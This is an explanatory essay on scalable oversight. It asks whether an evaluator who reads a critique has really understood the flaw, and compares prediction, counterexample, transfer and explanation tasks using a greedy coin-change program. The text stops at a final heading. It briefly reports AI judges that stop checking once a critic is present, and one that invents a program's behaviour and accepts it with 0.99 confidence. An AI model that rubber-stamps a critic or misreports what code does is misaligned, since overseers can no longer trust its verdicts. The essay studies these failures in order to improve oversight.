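# Testing whether an evaluator understood a flaw: prediction, counterexample and transfer tasks

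## Repeating a critique and understanding the flaw

An evaluator is a person or an AI model that judges a piece of work, for example whether a program is correct or an argument holds. A critique is a statement that the work contains a particular flaw, with a reason. In AI safety research, the author of the work is usually a language model, and the critic often is too. Researchers hope that a strong critic will let a weaker evaluator supervise a strong author, since checking a flaw that someone else has pointed out should be easier than finding it alone. The wider problem of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for the supervisor to check unaided is called scalable oversight.

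Anyone who has read a critique can repeat it, even without understanding the flaw. Understanding the flaw means knowing what goes wrong in the work and under which conditions. A test can instead require the evaluator to predict where the flawed work fails, construct a new case on which it fails, or recognise the same flaw in a different piece of work. It is disputed whether these tasks reveal understanding better than a restatement does.

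### Judging with an AI critic

In an early experiment at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries and gave the critiques to human labellers. Each labeller read a question about a passage and a summary that answered it, then listed every fault they could find. Labellers in the assisted group also saw up to eight critiques from the model, each with a button that copied it into their own list. Some summaries contained a planted flaw that another labeller had deliberately made hard to spot. Assisted labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labellers (both plus or minus 5 points).

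That is a real gain in finding flaws, but the design doesn't show how many labellers understood the flaws they found. Labellers who pressed the button took over the model's wording, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they took. An unedited critique looks the same in the record whether the labeller went back to the passage and confirmed the error or just thought the critique sounded plausible. There are signs that labellers filtered out some bad critiques, since the people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, even though the model's critiques were in general clearly less helpful than human ones. But labellers could have rejected the silly critiques without understanding the good ones.

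AI critics have since come into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that reads every proposed code change inside OpenAI and comments where it finds a problem. By October 2025, the reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. People at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. They could do so without understanding the flaw, since they often had OpenAI's coding agent Codex help with the fix.

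Even when an evaluator's verdict is right, it matters whether the evaluator understood the flaw, because critics make mistakes and an evaluator who merely follows the critic repeats them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A critic then agreed or disagreed with each answer and argued its case, and a weaker model acted as judge. By their counts, between 15% and 33% of the critic's objections on the programming problems were to correct programs, depending on the model. A judge who accepted every objection would have rejected all of those programs, and the researchers would have learned nothing from its verdicts that they couldn't have learned from the critic directly.

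The critic improved the judge's verdicts on three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally. It made no difference on the other two, where the critic was no better than the lone judge at telling good answers from bad ones and the judge checked less when it had a critic. For one of these judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, an AI reviewer of the transcripts found independent checking behind 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. Because there were only five pairings and the two problems occurred together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. A test of understanding ought to catch the judge's shift from checking to summarising.

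People make much the same mistake. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave human raters an AI fact-checking assistant. Raters relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and label, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and quoted evidence. Spending time on checking doesn't always prevent the mistake either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that participants grew more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

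### Four checks on one program

A small program illustrates the different checks. Given a set of coin values and an amount to pay, it repeatedly takes the largest coin that fits until the full amount is paid. Its author claims that it always uses the fewest coins. This is true for almost all real currencies (Suzuki and Miyashiro, 2021, *Characterization of canonical systems with six types of coins*), so an evaluator who tries the program on pocket change will probably see nothing wrong. The critic writes that taking the largest coin can leave a remainder that needs many coins.

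The critic is right. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the program pays 6 with three coins (4+1+1) when two (3+3) would be enough. The amount 6 with these coins is a counterexample to the author's claim, which means it meets the claim's conditions and makes the claim false. A counterexample to the claim that a program is correct is also called a failing input, a permitted input that produces the wrong output.

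A *restatement* is the evaluator's account of the critique, either repeated or in the evaluator's own words. "If you grab the biggest coin first, you may get stuck with a leftover that needs lots of small coins" is a decent one, but an evaluator could produce it by swapping each phrase of the critique for a synonym, with no idea of what the program does. A better restatement would add something the critic left out, which is that the program fails only where a different choice of coins lowers the total number of coins. With coins of 1, 5 and 10, for example, the program pays 14 as 10+1+1+1+1. The remainder takes four coins, but no other way of paying 14 uses fewer coins overall. An evaluator who adds this condition unprompted has gone beyond the critique, though the fuller sentence can also come from a textbook.

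In a *prediction task*, the evaluator receives several cases and says which ones the flawed work fails on and what it does in those cases. With coins of 1, 3 and 4 again, the cases could be the amounts from 5 to 10.

| Amount | The program pays | A way with the fewest coins | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4+1 | 4+1 | correct |
| 6 | 4+1+1 | 3+3 | fails |
| 7 | 4+3 | 4+3 | correct |
| 8 | 4+4 | 4+4 | correct |
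| 9 | 4+4+1 | 4+4+1 | correct |
| 10 | 4+4+1+1 | 4+3+3 | fails |

Of the amounts in the list, the program fails only on 6 and 10. Since *k* coins can pay at most 4*k*, an amount of exactly 4*k* needs at least *k* coins, and any larger amount needs at least *k*+1. The program uses this minimum whenever 0, 1 or 3 is left over after the fours. When 2 is left over, it adds two 1s to the *k* fours, for a total of *k*+2 coins. If it has used at least one 4, replacing that 4 and the two 1s with two 3s saves a coin. The program therefore also fails on 14, 18 and every fourth amount after that.

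Someone who has only memorised the standard example will mark 6 and miss 10, which is easy to catch. The rule "it fails whenever it pays out two or more 1s" is harder to catch, because it gets all six amounts right even though it doesn't mention whether a better alternative exists. With coins of 1, 5 and 6, the rule is wrong about 8, because the program pays 6+1+1 and every other way of paying 8 takes more coins. A prediction task therefore has to include cases where the tempting shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing is a smaller worry here, because an evaluator who tossed a coin for each amount would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. An evaluator could also work out the fewest coins for every amount by brute force and never use the critique.

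In a *construction task* the evaluator produces a new case on which the flawed work fails. One good answer is coins of 1, 5 and 6 with the amount 10, for which the program pays five coins (6+1+1+1+1) when two (5+5) would do. For systems of three coins, a marker can check the answer with a theorem by Kozen and Zaks, which Suzuki and Miyashiro restate. If the coins are 1, *c*₂ and *c*₃ in rising order, and dividing *c*₃ by *c*₂ gives quotient *q* and remainder *r*, then the program fails on some amount if and only if 0 < *r* < *c*₂ − *q*. For 1, 5 and 6, both *q* and *r* are 1, so the condition is 0 < 1 < 4 and a failing amount exists. For 1, 5 and 10 the remainder is 0, so an evaluator who submits those coins fails the task whatever the amount. Kozen and Zaks also show that the smallest failing amount lies strictly between *c*₃ + 1 and *c*₂ + *c*₃. With coins of 1, 3 and 4 that leaves only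 6, and with 1, 5 and 6 it leaves 8, 9 and 10, of which only 10 fails.

One memorised answer to a construction task is coins of 1, 3 and 4 with the amount 6, which is widely circulated, so a marker can refuse it. A memorised recipe is harder to rule out. For example, the program fails on coins of 1, *n* and *n*+1 with the amount 2*n* for every *n* from 3 upwards. The good answer above is this recipe with *n* = 5. An evaluator who had memorised the recipe could produce any number of failing inputs without being able to say why they fail. Asking for coins with no two consecutive values would block it. Coins of 1, 10 and 25 with the amount 30 would then be a valid answer, since the program uses six coins when three 10s are enough.

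In a *transfer task* the evaluator recognises or uses the same flaw in a different program or argument. Suppose a conference needs interpreters for six languages and wants to hire as few people as possible. One candidate speaks French, German, Italian and Spanish, a second speaks Arabic, French and German, and a third speaks Italian, Japanese and Spanish. A method that always hires whoever covers the most missing languages will take the first candidate and then need both of the others for Arabic and Japanese. It hires three people, although the second and third could have covered all six languages. The choice that looks best at the first step leaves a remainder that takes too many further choices to cover, just as the 4 does when the program pays 6.

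Computer scientists call methods of this kind greedy. An evaluator who has learned only that greedy methods fail will correctly reject the interpreter plan without understanding its flaw. The task therefore also needs a greedy method that works. For example, if the aim is to pick the three parcels out of ten with the greatest total weight, taking the heaviest remaining parcel three times is greedy and always correct. An evaluator who rejects this method too was reacting to the word "greedy".

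### False passes and false fails

A false pass occurs when an evaluator passes a check without understanding the flaw. The reworded critique, the rule about two 1s, the recipe with *n* and *n*+1 and the reaction to the word "greedy" can all produce one. A false fail occurs when an evaluator who understands the flaw fails a check. For example, someone who sees why the coin program goes wrong might offer coins of 1, 2 and 3 with the amount 4 as a counterexample, without counting the coins each solution uses. The program pays 3+1 and the alternative is 2+2, so both use two coins and the case is not a counterexample. Another evaluator might understand the flaw in the coin program but fail the transfer task because the hiring problem confused them.

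Transcripts from Elasky and colleagues contain behaviour close to these checks, although nobody had set the judges a test of understanding. In one case, the program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes, but it accepted sums that no such tree can have. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample inputs and passed the program. When a critic argued that the program's lower limit was too low, the judge worked out the true limit again and made up a three-node case that neither debater had tried, on which the program failed. This was effectively a construction task, and it is good evidence that the judge had followed the point, unless it already knew the problem.

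In another transcript, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this input and correctly concluded that the program was wrong, but said it printed 0. The judge invented a special case that the code does not contain, reported that the program prints 1, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. A prediction task asking "what does it print for 0?" would have exposed the judge's error. It would also have shown that the critic got the program's behaviour wrong despite reaching the right verdict and naming a failing input.

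Right verdicts can hide the same gap. The AI reviewer that read the transcripts flagged between 30% and 75% of the weakest judge's correct rejections as lucky, meaning that the judge had not done the work that would justify them. The range covers debates with a critic and sessions without one, and no human checked the reviewer's labels, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even the low end is a lot of luck. (Whether evaluators who pass a check go on to give better verdicts is a separate question.)

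There are three main views on which evidence of understanding to trust. The first is that using the flaw to make a prediction, construct a counterexample or transfer it to a new case is better evidence than restating it, because the evaluator can't copy the answers from the critique. The second is that an explanation in the evaluator's own words is better evidence, because an evaluator can find a failing input by trial and error, and only an explanation shows the evaluator's reasoning. The third is that every task has its own false passes and false fails, so only a pattern of results across several tasks can support the claim that an evaluator understood.

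## The case for making the evaluator use the flaw

People who favour prediction, counterexample and transfer tasks argue that understanding something requires being able to use it, and that knowing a correct statement about it isn't enough. In a well-known example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a house burns down and a father tells his young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The son now knows why the house burned down and can tell anyone who asks. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he couldn't say whether the neighbours' house is at risk or what an electrician should have done. An evaluator who has just read a critique can be in the same position, able to repeat a true statement from a well-informed source but unable to do anything else with it.

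### Understanding as an ability

The philosopher Alison Hills gives a detailed version of this claim in *Understanding Why* (2016). She argues that understanding why something is so requires both a correct belief about the reason and a grasp of how the reason and the fact are connected. Once you grasp that connection, she writes, "you have that relationship under your control". She divides this control into six abilities, which are applied below to the coin program.

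| Ability on Hills's list | What it means for the coin program |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow the critic's account of why the program fails on 6 with coins of 1, 3 and 4 |
| Explain in one's own words | Give that account in fresh words |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Conclude that the program fails on 6, given that taking the 4 leaves 2 to pay in 1s when two 3s would have paid everything |
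| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Conclude that it fails on 10 with coins of 1, 5 and 6, given that taking the 6 leaves 4 to pay in 1s when two 5s would have paid everything |
| Give the reason for the fact | Say why it fails on 6, knowing only that it does |
| Give a similar reason for a similar fact | Say why it fails on 10 with coins of 1, 5 and 6, knowing only that it does |

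The items about similar cases most directly support transfer tasks. Hills asks only that the new case be similar and not identical. A new set of coins clearly qualifies, and so does the plan for hiring interpreters if "similar" is read generously. The list supports construction tasks only indirectly. It doesn't include inventing a case, but an evaluator who invents a set of coins still has to draw the right conclusion about it.

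On a view like this, it doesn't matter that the evaluator learned of the flaw from a critic. Understanding, unlike knowledge, depends on what a person can now do rather than on how they came by a belief. An evaluator who learned of the flaw a minute ago can understand it as well as the person who discovered it.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that a good explanation lets us say what would have happened if things had been different. Philosophers often illustrate the point with a magician who casts a spell on some salt, which then dissolves in water. "All salt under this spell dissolves in water" is true, and the result follows from it, but it explains nothing because the salt would have dissolved without the spell. Woodward wasn't proposing a test for people, but his idea can easily be adapted into one by asking an evaluator what would happen if the program or its input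 were different.

Suppose the programmer responds to the critique by repairing the coin program. The new version runs the old method twice, once with all the coins and once without the largest, and keeps whichever result uses fewer coins. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, this fixes the standard example, because the second run pays 6 as 3+3. But the new version still fails on 10. It pays 4+4+1+1 with all the coins and 3+3+3+1 without the 4, which is four coins either way, while 4+3+3 uses only three. An evaluator who has learned only that the largest coin can leave an awkward remainder will probably accept the repair. One who understands the flaw will see that the program must be able to use a 4 once and then stop using it. Judging repairs is also a large part of evaluators' work in practice. Engineers at OpenAI, for example, do it when they change their code after an AI reviewer's comment.

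A question of Woodward's kind can change the coins instead. If the currency gains a coin of 5, the failure on 6 disappears, since 5+1 is as short as 3+3. But a new failure appears on 7, which the program pays as 5+1+1 instead of 4+3. Questions like this are prediction tasks, the type that Woodward's account supports most directly. In a construction task, the evaluator works in reverse, starting from the failure and looking for a change that would cause it.

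Henk de Regt's *Scientific understanding* ties understanding most closely to prediction. It equates understanding a phenomenon with being able to use a theory to predict how it will behave. In a later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he adds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, anyone who follows the theory that a gas consists of moving particles can see that heating a gas in a sealed container makes the particles hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises.

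A critique can be treated as a small theory of where a program goes wrong. With coins of 1, 20 and 21 and the amount 40, an evaluator who understands the critique sees almost at once that the program will take the 21 and then need nineteen 1s, when two 20s would have been enough. Someone who tries every combination of coins gets the same answer, but isn't using the ability de Regt describes, which works "without exact calculation". A tester therefore has a reason to limit the time or take away the computer. This restriction is harder to enforce with an AI evaluator, because a model without access to a computer can still work through the combinations in its reasoning.

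The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an evaluator who needs pencil and paper may still understand the flaw. A bigger problem with relying on de Regt is that he argues false theories can provide understanding. One of his examples is phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed escaped from burning materials. Phlogiston doesn't exist, but they used it to explain and predict a good deal about combustion. The rule that the coin program "fails whenever it pays out two or more 1s" is similar. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it is right about every amount from 3 upwards, but for the wrong reason. Successful predictions on one set of coins therefore don't establish that an evaluator understands the flaw.

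### Remembering a critique and picturing the flaw

Research on reading helps explain why repetition is such weak evidence of understanding. In *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension* (1983), the linguist Teun van Dijk and the psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished a reader's memory of a text from the reader's model of the situation it describes. The memory, which they called the textbase, contains the text's statements and the links between them. To build the situation model, the reader has to combine those statements with prior knowledge of the subject.

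In one of Kintsch's later examples, a two-sentence text explains that babies with a septal defect look purple because their blood can't get rid of enough carbon dioxide through the lungs. A reader can remember both sentences and how they connect, and correctly answer "why does the baby look purple?", without knowing what a septum is. Only a reader who knows that it is the wall between the two sides of the heart can picture used blood leaking through a hole and mixing with fresh blood, and so work out what closing the hole would do.

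An evaluator can repeat a critique, and often paraphrase it, using only the textbase. Kintsch treats memory for exact wording as a separate, shallower level. The textbase holds what the sentences say, however they are worded, so a reader can use it to give a faithful account in entirely new words. For the coin program, the textbase contains a largest coin, a remainder and many small coins. The situation model must also contain the other ways of paying the same amount, which the critic never mentioned. The evaluator must supply them to predict that 14 is safe with coins of 1, 5 and 10, even though the program pays out four 1s.

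No task draws only on memory of the text or only on the situation model, the reader's mental model of what the text describes. A good situation model makes a text easier to remember, and a reader who already knows the subject may answer a prediction question without having taken in the text. For example, an evaluator who took an algorithms course last year might predict every failure of the coin program without learning anything from the critic. But experiments have found readers who do well on recall and badly on inference, so the distinction does separate people in practice.

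Kintsch's theory is about human readers and doesn't describe how language models work. A model usually has the whole critique in its context when it answers, so it doesn't need to remember anything. If anything, this makes its restatement weaker evidence of understanding than a person's, since a person who recalls a critique a day later has at least had to store it.

### Kumar's Refute questions

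Programming teachers had a similar problem with students who could talk about code. Their usual remedy was the "explain in plain English" question, in which a student reads a piece of code and describes its purpose. Kumar (2021) proposed an alternative in *Refute*. A Refute question shows the student a program and a task it fails to carry out, and the student must give an input that demonstrates the failure. This is a construction task, except that no critic has told the student what is wrong.

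ICCE's *The 1st Workshop on Assessments with Refute Problems* (2025), a meeting for programming teachers, adds that the incorrect solution should be plausible. To answer, the student has to demonstrate a mismatch between the solution and the task, which means understanding both. The coin program makes a good Refute question. A student who misses that the task asks for the fewest coins will find nothing wrong, because the program always pays the right amount. Another student might know this but misread the code and think it takes the smallest coin first. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, this student could offer the amount 3, expecting the program to pay 1+1+1. The program pays a single 3, so the student's answer is wrong. Even a student who has read both the task and the code correctly still has to find an amount for which the program uses more coins than necessary, and it doesn't do so for 5, 7,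 8 or 9.

Kumar's reasons for the format concerned fairness and marking as much as depth of understanding. In *Explain in Plain Language Questions with Indic Languages*, Smith, Kumar and Denny (2024) say the goal is to test comprehension of the task and the code together, without relying on the student's ability to describe the code's purpose or its error. Many students in India learn programming in a second or third language, and a student who understands the code can easily fail because they explain it badly in that language. When Fowler, Chen and Zilles (2021) interviewed faculty elsewhere about "explain in plain English" questions, grading and students with English as a second language both came up as issues. Writing down a failing input takes hardly any English, although the student still has to read the task.

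A computer can mark the answer by running it. *BugSpotter* (2024), a tool that generates debugging exercises, shows how. The student submits an input, the output they expect from the buggy program and the output that would be correct. The tool runs both the buggy program and a corrected version on the input, and the answer passes if it meets three conditions:

- the two programs give different outputs;
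- the corrected program's output matches the one the student called correct;
- the buggy program's output matches the one the student predicted for it.

With only the first condition, guessing would succeed fairly often. The coin program with coins of 1, 3 and 4 fails on 24 of the amounts from 1 to 100, so a random guess from that range would have a 24% chance of passing. Asking for both outputs makes guessing much harder, because a student who submits 10 must also state that the program uses four coins and that three would be enough. The stated outputs also help to locate a mistake. If the student gives the wrong value for the correct output, that suggests they misread the task, while a wrong value for the buggy output suggests they misread the code.

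Teachers can also check whether a student understands the task without showing them any code. A talk at the programming and software testing conferences ECOOP and ISSTA (2021) presented a method in which students write test cases before programming. Software then runs their tests against hidden correct and incorrect programs. If a student has misunderstood the task, their tests and their own program may share the same mistake, so running the tests on that program would not reveal it.

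Kumar and Raman (2023) call refute questions "often autogradable" in *Helping Students Develop a Critical Eye with Refute Questions*. This used to set them clearly apart from explanations, but machines can now mark explanations too. Smith and colleagues tested a method in which a language model turns the student's explanation into a program, and the explanation passes if that program behaves like the original. To see how well this works across languages, they took English descriptions that passed and had computing teachers translate them into ten Indian languages. In Hindi, 83.6% of the 482 translations passed, compared with 60.4% of 545 in Tamil. The translators may have caused some of the failures, and newer models would probably do better than the 2024 version of GPT-4o used in the test.

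Smith and colleagues also report that the method can't tell a student who describes the purpose of the code from one who recites it line by line. A better model wouldn't fix this, because both descriptions produce a working program. The automatic marker therefore accepts the kind of restatement that a test of understanding is supposed to catch. In contrast, reciting the coin program's steps doesn't give a student an amount on which the program fails.

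To mark failing inputs automatically, BugSpotter needs a corrected program to compare with. But when a weak evaluator judges a strong model's work, there may be no corrected program that anyone trusts. Sometimes the evaluator can instead supply a better answer along with the failing input. To show that the coin program fails on 10 with coins of 1, 5 and 6, the evaluator only has to write down 5+5 and count the coins. This doesn't work when a better answer is hard to find or check.

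Kumar, Sangeetha and Agarwal (2026), in *Understanding Refute Problem Difficulty for Learners in Indian Computing Education*, write that earlier work has demonstrated that Refute questions measure comprehension of both tasks and code. But Kumar wrote or co-wrote all three papers they cite, and one is a position paper. They also say that little is known about what makes the questions difficult. Independent studies that compare the format with explanation would be stronger evidence, though these limits aren't a reason to dismiss it.

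Teachers have nevertheless begun to use the name for exam questions about AI output. The *ACM Task Force on Generative AI and Programming Assessment Final Report* (Gordon, Denny and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of how instructors have adapted their courses to AI. Two of the 14 examples it sorts into categories are under "Refute AI". In one, exam questions ask "ChatGPT said this was true, why is it wrong?" In the other, students decide on paper whether to accept code presented as an AI's suggestion. As described, the first requires an explanation and the second a verdict, but neither requires a failing input, so their adoption is little evidence for Kumar's format. Researchers have kept closer to that format with AI evaluators. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) prompts language models for an input that satisfies all of a problem's constraints and makes a given program fail.

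In AI oversight, requiring a failing input helps guard against false critiques, which matters less in a classroom, where the teacher knows that the program is wrong. An evaluator can restate a false critique as easily as a true one, but can't construct a failing input for a correct program, because none exists. If the judges in the programming experiment by Elasky and colleagues had needed a failing input before accepting an objection, they couldn't have accepted any of the critic's objections to correct programs. But failing to find such an input doesn't show that a program is correct, since the evaluator may not have looked hard enough.

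### Explaining is on Hills's list too

Hills's account supports these tasks only in part, because three of the six abilities she lists are abilities to explain. One is explaining in one's own words, and the other two involve giving the reason behind a fact. By her standard, an evaluator who predicts every failure but can't say why falls short, as does one who explains well but can't predict. De Regt also argues in his 2017 book that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they have an explanation of it, and that being able to use a theory matters because it lets them build explanations.

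The objection is right about what understanding is. Hills gives no reason to rank use above explanation, so her account doesn't support replacing explanations with failing inputs. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that her list is too narrow for moral understanding, partly because it leaves out first-hand experience. That would be a reason to add to the list, and explanation would still belong on it.

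Supporters of use can still answer that a good test needn't mirror the definition of what it tests. Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, complains that the philosophical accounts he examines cover how to recognise understanding but not what it is. That may be a defect in a theory, but a tester only needs to recognise understanding. For a tester, the important difference between Hills's abilities is how easily someone can fake them, which depends on what that person has just read. An evaluator who has read a critique can repeat its explanation without understanding it, but can't copy from it how the program behaves on an amount the critic didn't mention.

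This reply works only against explanations of the same case as the critique. Hills's list also includes giving the reason for a similar fact, which an evaluator can't do simply by copying a critique of the original case. Suppose an evaluator learns that the coin program also fails on 12 with coins of 1, 3, 4 and 5, and is asked why. They have to notice that the program returns 5+5+1+1 and that 5+4+3 uses fewer coins. That explanation is in the evaluator's own words, and giving it takes the same grasp of the flaw as a transfer task.

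## The case for explanation in the evaluator's own words

A failing input proves that a program is wrong, but not that the evaluator knows why. Suppose the coin program has a second bug that makes it sort coin values as if they were words, so it ranks 5 above 10. With coins of 1, 5 and 10, it then pays 10 as 5+5 instead of a single 10. An evaluator who submits this case has found a real failure, but one unrelated to the critique, since taking the largest coin first always works with these coins. A marker who only runs the program will accept the answer, but asking the evaluator why the program fails will show which bug they have in mind.

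Explanation also works as a test when the flawed work is not a program. Suppose a school claims that its new lunches raised exam results, and a critic points out that the school hired four more teachers in the same year. The evaluator can't demonstrate this flaw with an input that produces a wrong output, but they can explain it, and a marker can grade the explanation with a rubric, as some researchers do for flaws in research designs.

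An evaluator can also explain a flaw without having to find an example of it. Many programs decide whether two files are identical by comparing checksums, short codes computed from the files. A critic could object that some different files must share a checksum, because there are more possible files than checksums. Most people can follow that objection, but the designers of good checksums try to make such a pair practically impossible to find. If the task were to produce one, nearly everyone who understood the flaw would fail.

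### Repeating, paraphrasing and naming the mechanism

The strength of this case depends on what the marker accepts as an explanation. An evaluator can repeat or paraphrase the critic's sentence without knowing anything about the program. A better answer explains the mechanism: "The program never takes a coin back. Once it has put down the 4, it has to make up the other 2 in 1s, so it never tries 3+3." The critic didn't mention that the program can't take back a coin or that 3+3 is a better payment. Someone who had never seen the critique could use this answer to work out why the program also fails on 10.

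But a careful critic will also name the mechanism, which the evaluator can then paraphrase. As the critique becomes more complete, a good explanation becomes weaker evidence that the evaluator understood the flaw.

### Explaining code in plain English

Much of the evidence on explanations comes from the "explain in plain English" questions that programming teachers set. *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills* (Lister, Fidge and Teague, 2009) gives the example of a function called "enigma", which goes through a list of numbers, returns False if any number is larger than the next one, and otherwise returns True. A good answer is that it checks whether the list is sorted. A student who describes the loop, the comparison and the two return statements may be right about every line without seeing the function's purpose. Researchers call the line-by-line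 answer multi-structural and the answer that states the purpose relational. Academics who were given the same question in an earlier study almost always stated the purpose.

Lister and colleagues set four of these questions in an exam, along with three tracing questions and a code-writing task. Tracing is a prediction task in which the student says what a working program prints. The researchers analysed the 146 students who had done well on three easier questions. The table leaves out the nine who scored zero on either tracing or explaining.

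| | Explained 1 or 2 functions well | Explained 3 or 4 functions well |
|---|---|---|
| Traced 2 or 3 programs correctly | 24 students | 98 students |
| Traced 1 program correctly | 10 students | 5 students |

Nearly all the good explainers (98 out of 103) could also trace, while 24 of the 122 good tracers explained poorly. This favours explanation only in the sense that it was the harder test and fewer students passed it. In the writing task, students had to write code to find the elements that occur exactly twice in a list. Of the 56 who had explained all four functions well, 70% wrote a good solution, compared with one of the five who had explained none well. A good explanation was therefore a useful but imperfect sign that a student could write the code.

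An earlier study by Lopez and colleagues, with only 38 students, arranged these skills in a hierarchy with writing at the top. Researchers often quote its finding that tracing accounts for 15% of the variation in writing scores and explaining for 7%, but that the two together account for 46%. If the smaller figures were each skill's share on its own, the combined figure wouldn't be that high unless tracing and explaining were almost perfectly correlated. They are probably what each skill adds once the other is known. In that case, tracing also accounts for most of the variation in writing scores that explaining does.

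Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, repeated the analysis with more than 600 students and four exams. In most of their tracing questions, the student saw a program with one value missing and had to supply a value that made it produce a given output. These questions are closer to a construction task than anything in the earlier studies, although the student had to produce a specified output rather than a failure.

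All the skills were closely related. In the best-fitting model for the second exam, the three links between skills had weights of 0.78, 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 would be close to a perfect match. But the original hierarchy did badly, ranking 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th on the four exams among the 151 possible arrangements in which writing doesn't predict the other skills. Fowler and colleagues concluded that data of this kind show which skills go together, but not which one comes first or causes another. For example, a student who practises a lot will get better at all of them.

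Better support for preferring explanation comes from evidence that students can write working code without understanding it. *What does this Python code do?* (van der Werf, Aivaloglou and colleagues, 2022) cites two relevant studies. In one, students thought aloud as they programmed, and some reached working code by trial and error without understanding the concepts they were supposed to be learning. In the other, students who had written correct programs struggled to explain their own code. An evaluator could likewise find a failing input by changing numbers until something breaks, without understanding the flaw.

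Their own analysis of explanations from a course with 182 participants is less encouraging. The students concentrated on what a program prints and more often left out where it sets its variables or asks for input. A marker can't tell whether a student didn't understand the missing part or thought it wasn't worth mentioning. Knowledge from outside programming also improved some answers and worsened others, so an explanation may partly describe what the student expected the code to do.

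### What eleven researchers did with borderline answers

Marking an explanation is harder than running a program on an input. In *How should we 'Explain in plain English'?*, Fowler, Chen and Zilles (2021) interviewed eleven researchers who study introductory programming and asked them to score student answers, typically 16 each. The interviewers had picked answers that were difficult to score.

A function returned the index (position) of the smallest number in a list. One student wrote that it "returns the smallest index in list x", which uses the right words but describes the start of the list. Another student described the function correctly, but line by line. One researcher gave the first answer no marks and the second full marks, while another gave the first 25% and the second no marks.

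The markers also disagreed about what to mark. Roughly half tried to estimate how well the student understood the code. The rest marked what the student had communicated, because they thought guessing at understanding was too difficult or too open to bias. One wanted to mark only the student's actual words.

A single letter sometimes affected the mark an explanation received. One function counts how often the number y occurs in the list x. A student wrote that it counts "how many values in x are equal to values in y". Most of the researchers first took the second "values" to mean that the student thought y was a list. Some then considered that the student might be writing in a second language, and they gave the answer full or nearly full marks.

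Their marking habits make sense for beginners but would cause problems with critiques. Many gave "the smallest index" about half marks because it contained the right words, but an evaluator can get those words from the critique they have just read. The researchers also agreed that beginners needn't describe corner cases, the unusual inputs where a program's behaviour is easy to get wrong. Nobody took marks off "Return the index of the minimum number in given list", even though it doesn't say which index the function returns when the minimum appears twice. But flaws are often found in corner cases. If the task had asked for the last index of the minimum and the function returned the first, that answer would miss the flaw and still get full marks.

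In their exam, Lister and colleagues told students to say only what the code would be used for, not how it works. But explaining a flaw requires saying how the code works, since an evaluator can know exactly what the coin program is for and have no idea why it fails. So the close link between explaining and tracing applies to a kind of explanation that evaluators of flawed work don't usually give.

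Markers can reduce their disagreements. Most of the interviewees insisted on teaching students what a good answer looks like, and those who had done so felt justified in marking more strictly. In the later replication, two staff members marked every explanation and a third helped settle disagreements. This takes a lot of work, which is one reason teachers seldom use the questions.

### Seven kinds of question about a proof

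A mathematics student reading a proof is in much the same position as an evaluator reading a critique. Someone else has done the reasoning, and the teacher wants to know whether the student followed it. In *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012) proposed a model with seven kinds of question for testing this.

A standard proof that there are infinitely many primes shows how they work. Suppose there are only finitely many. We can multiply them all together and add 1 to get a number *n*. Some prime *q* divides *n*. Since *q* is one of the primes we multiplied, it also divides their product, so it must divide the difference between *n* and the product, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so there must be infinitely many primes.

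| Kind of question | An example for this proof |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | What does it mean for *q* to divide *n*? |
| Logical status of statements | Is the finite list of primes a fact or an assumption? |
| Justification of claims | Why must *q* be on the list? |
| Summary through high-level ideas | What is the main idea of the proof? |
| Modular structure | Which steps show that *q* divides 1, and why does the proof need them? |
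| Transfer to another context | Can a similar method show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4? |
| Illustration with examples | If the list were 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, what would *n* be, and which primes divide it? |

The model includes both restatement and use without ranking them. *Proof comprehension questions*, a University of Edinburgh blog post, describes multiple-choice questions based on the model for a third-year course, where the average score was around 75%.

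The last question in the table separates two readers who might write the same summary. Some people remember the proof as "multiply the primes, add 1, and you get a new prime". Here *n* is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509, so it isn't prime. A reader who understood the proof will expect only that the prime factors of *n* are missing from the list.

In a note on one of their examples, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues warn that a student might answer a question about justification by matching symbols, without understanding the proof. To address this, they suggest showing the student a poor choice for one of the values in the proof and asking why the proof would then fail. The student still has to give an explanation, but of a case that the text doesn't cover.

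### Summaries in forty words

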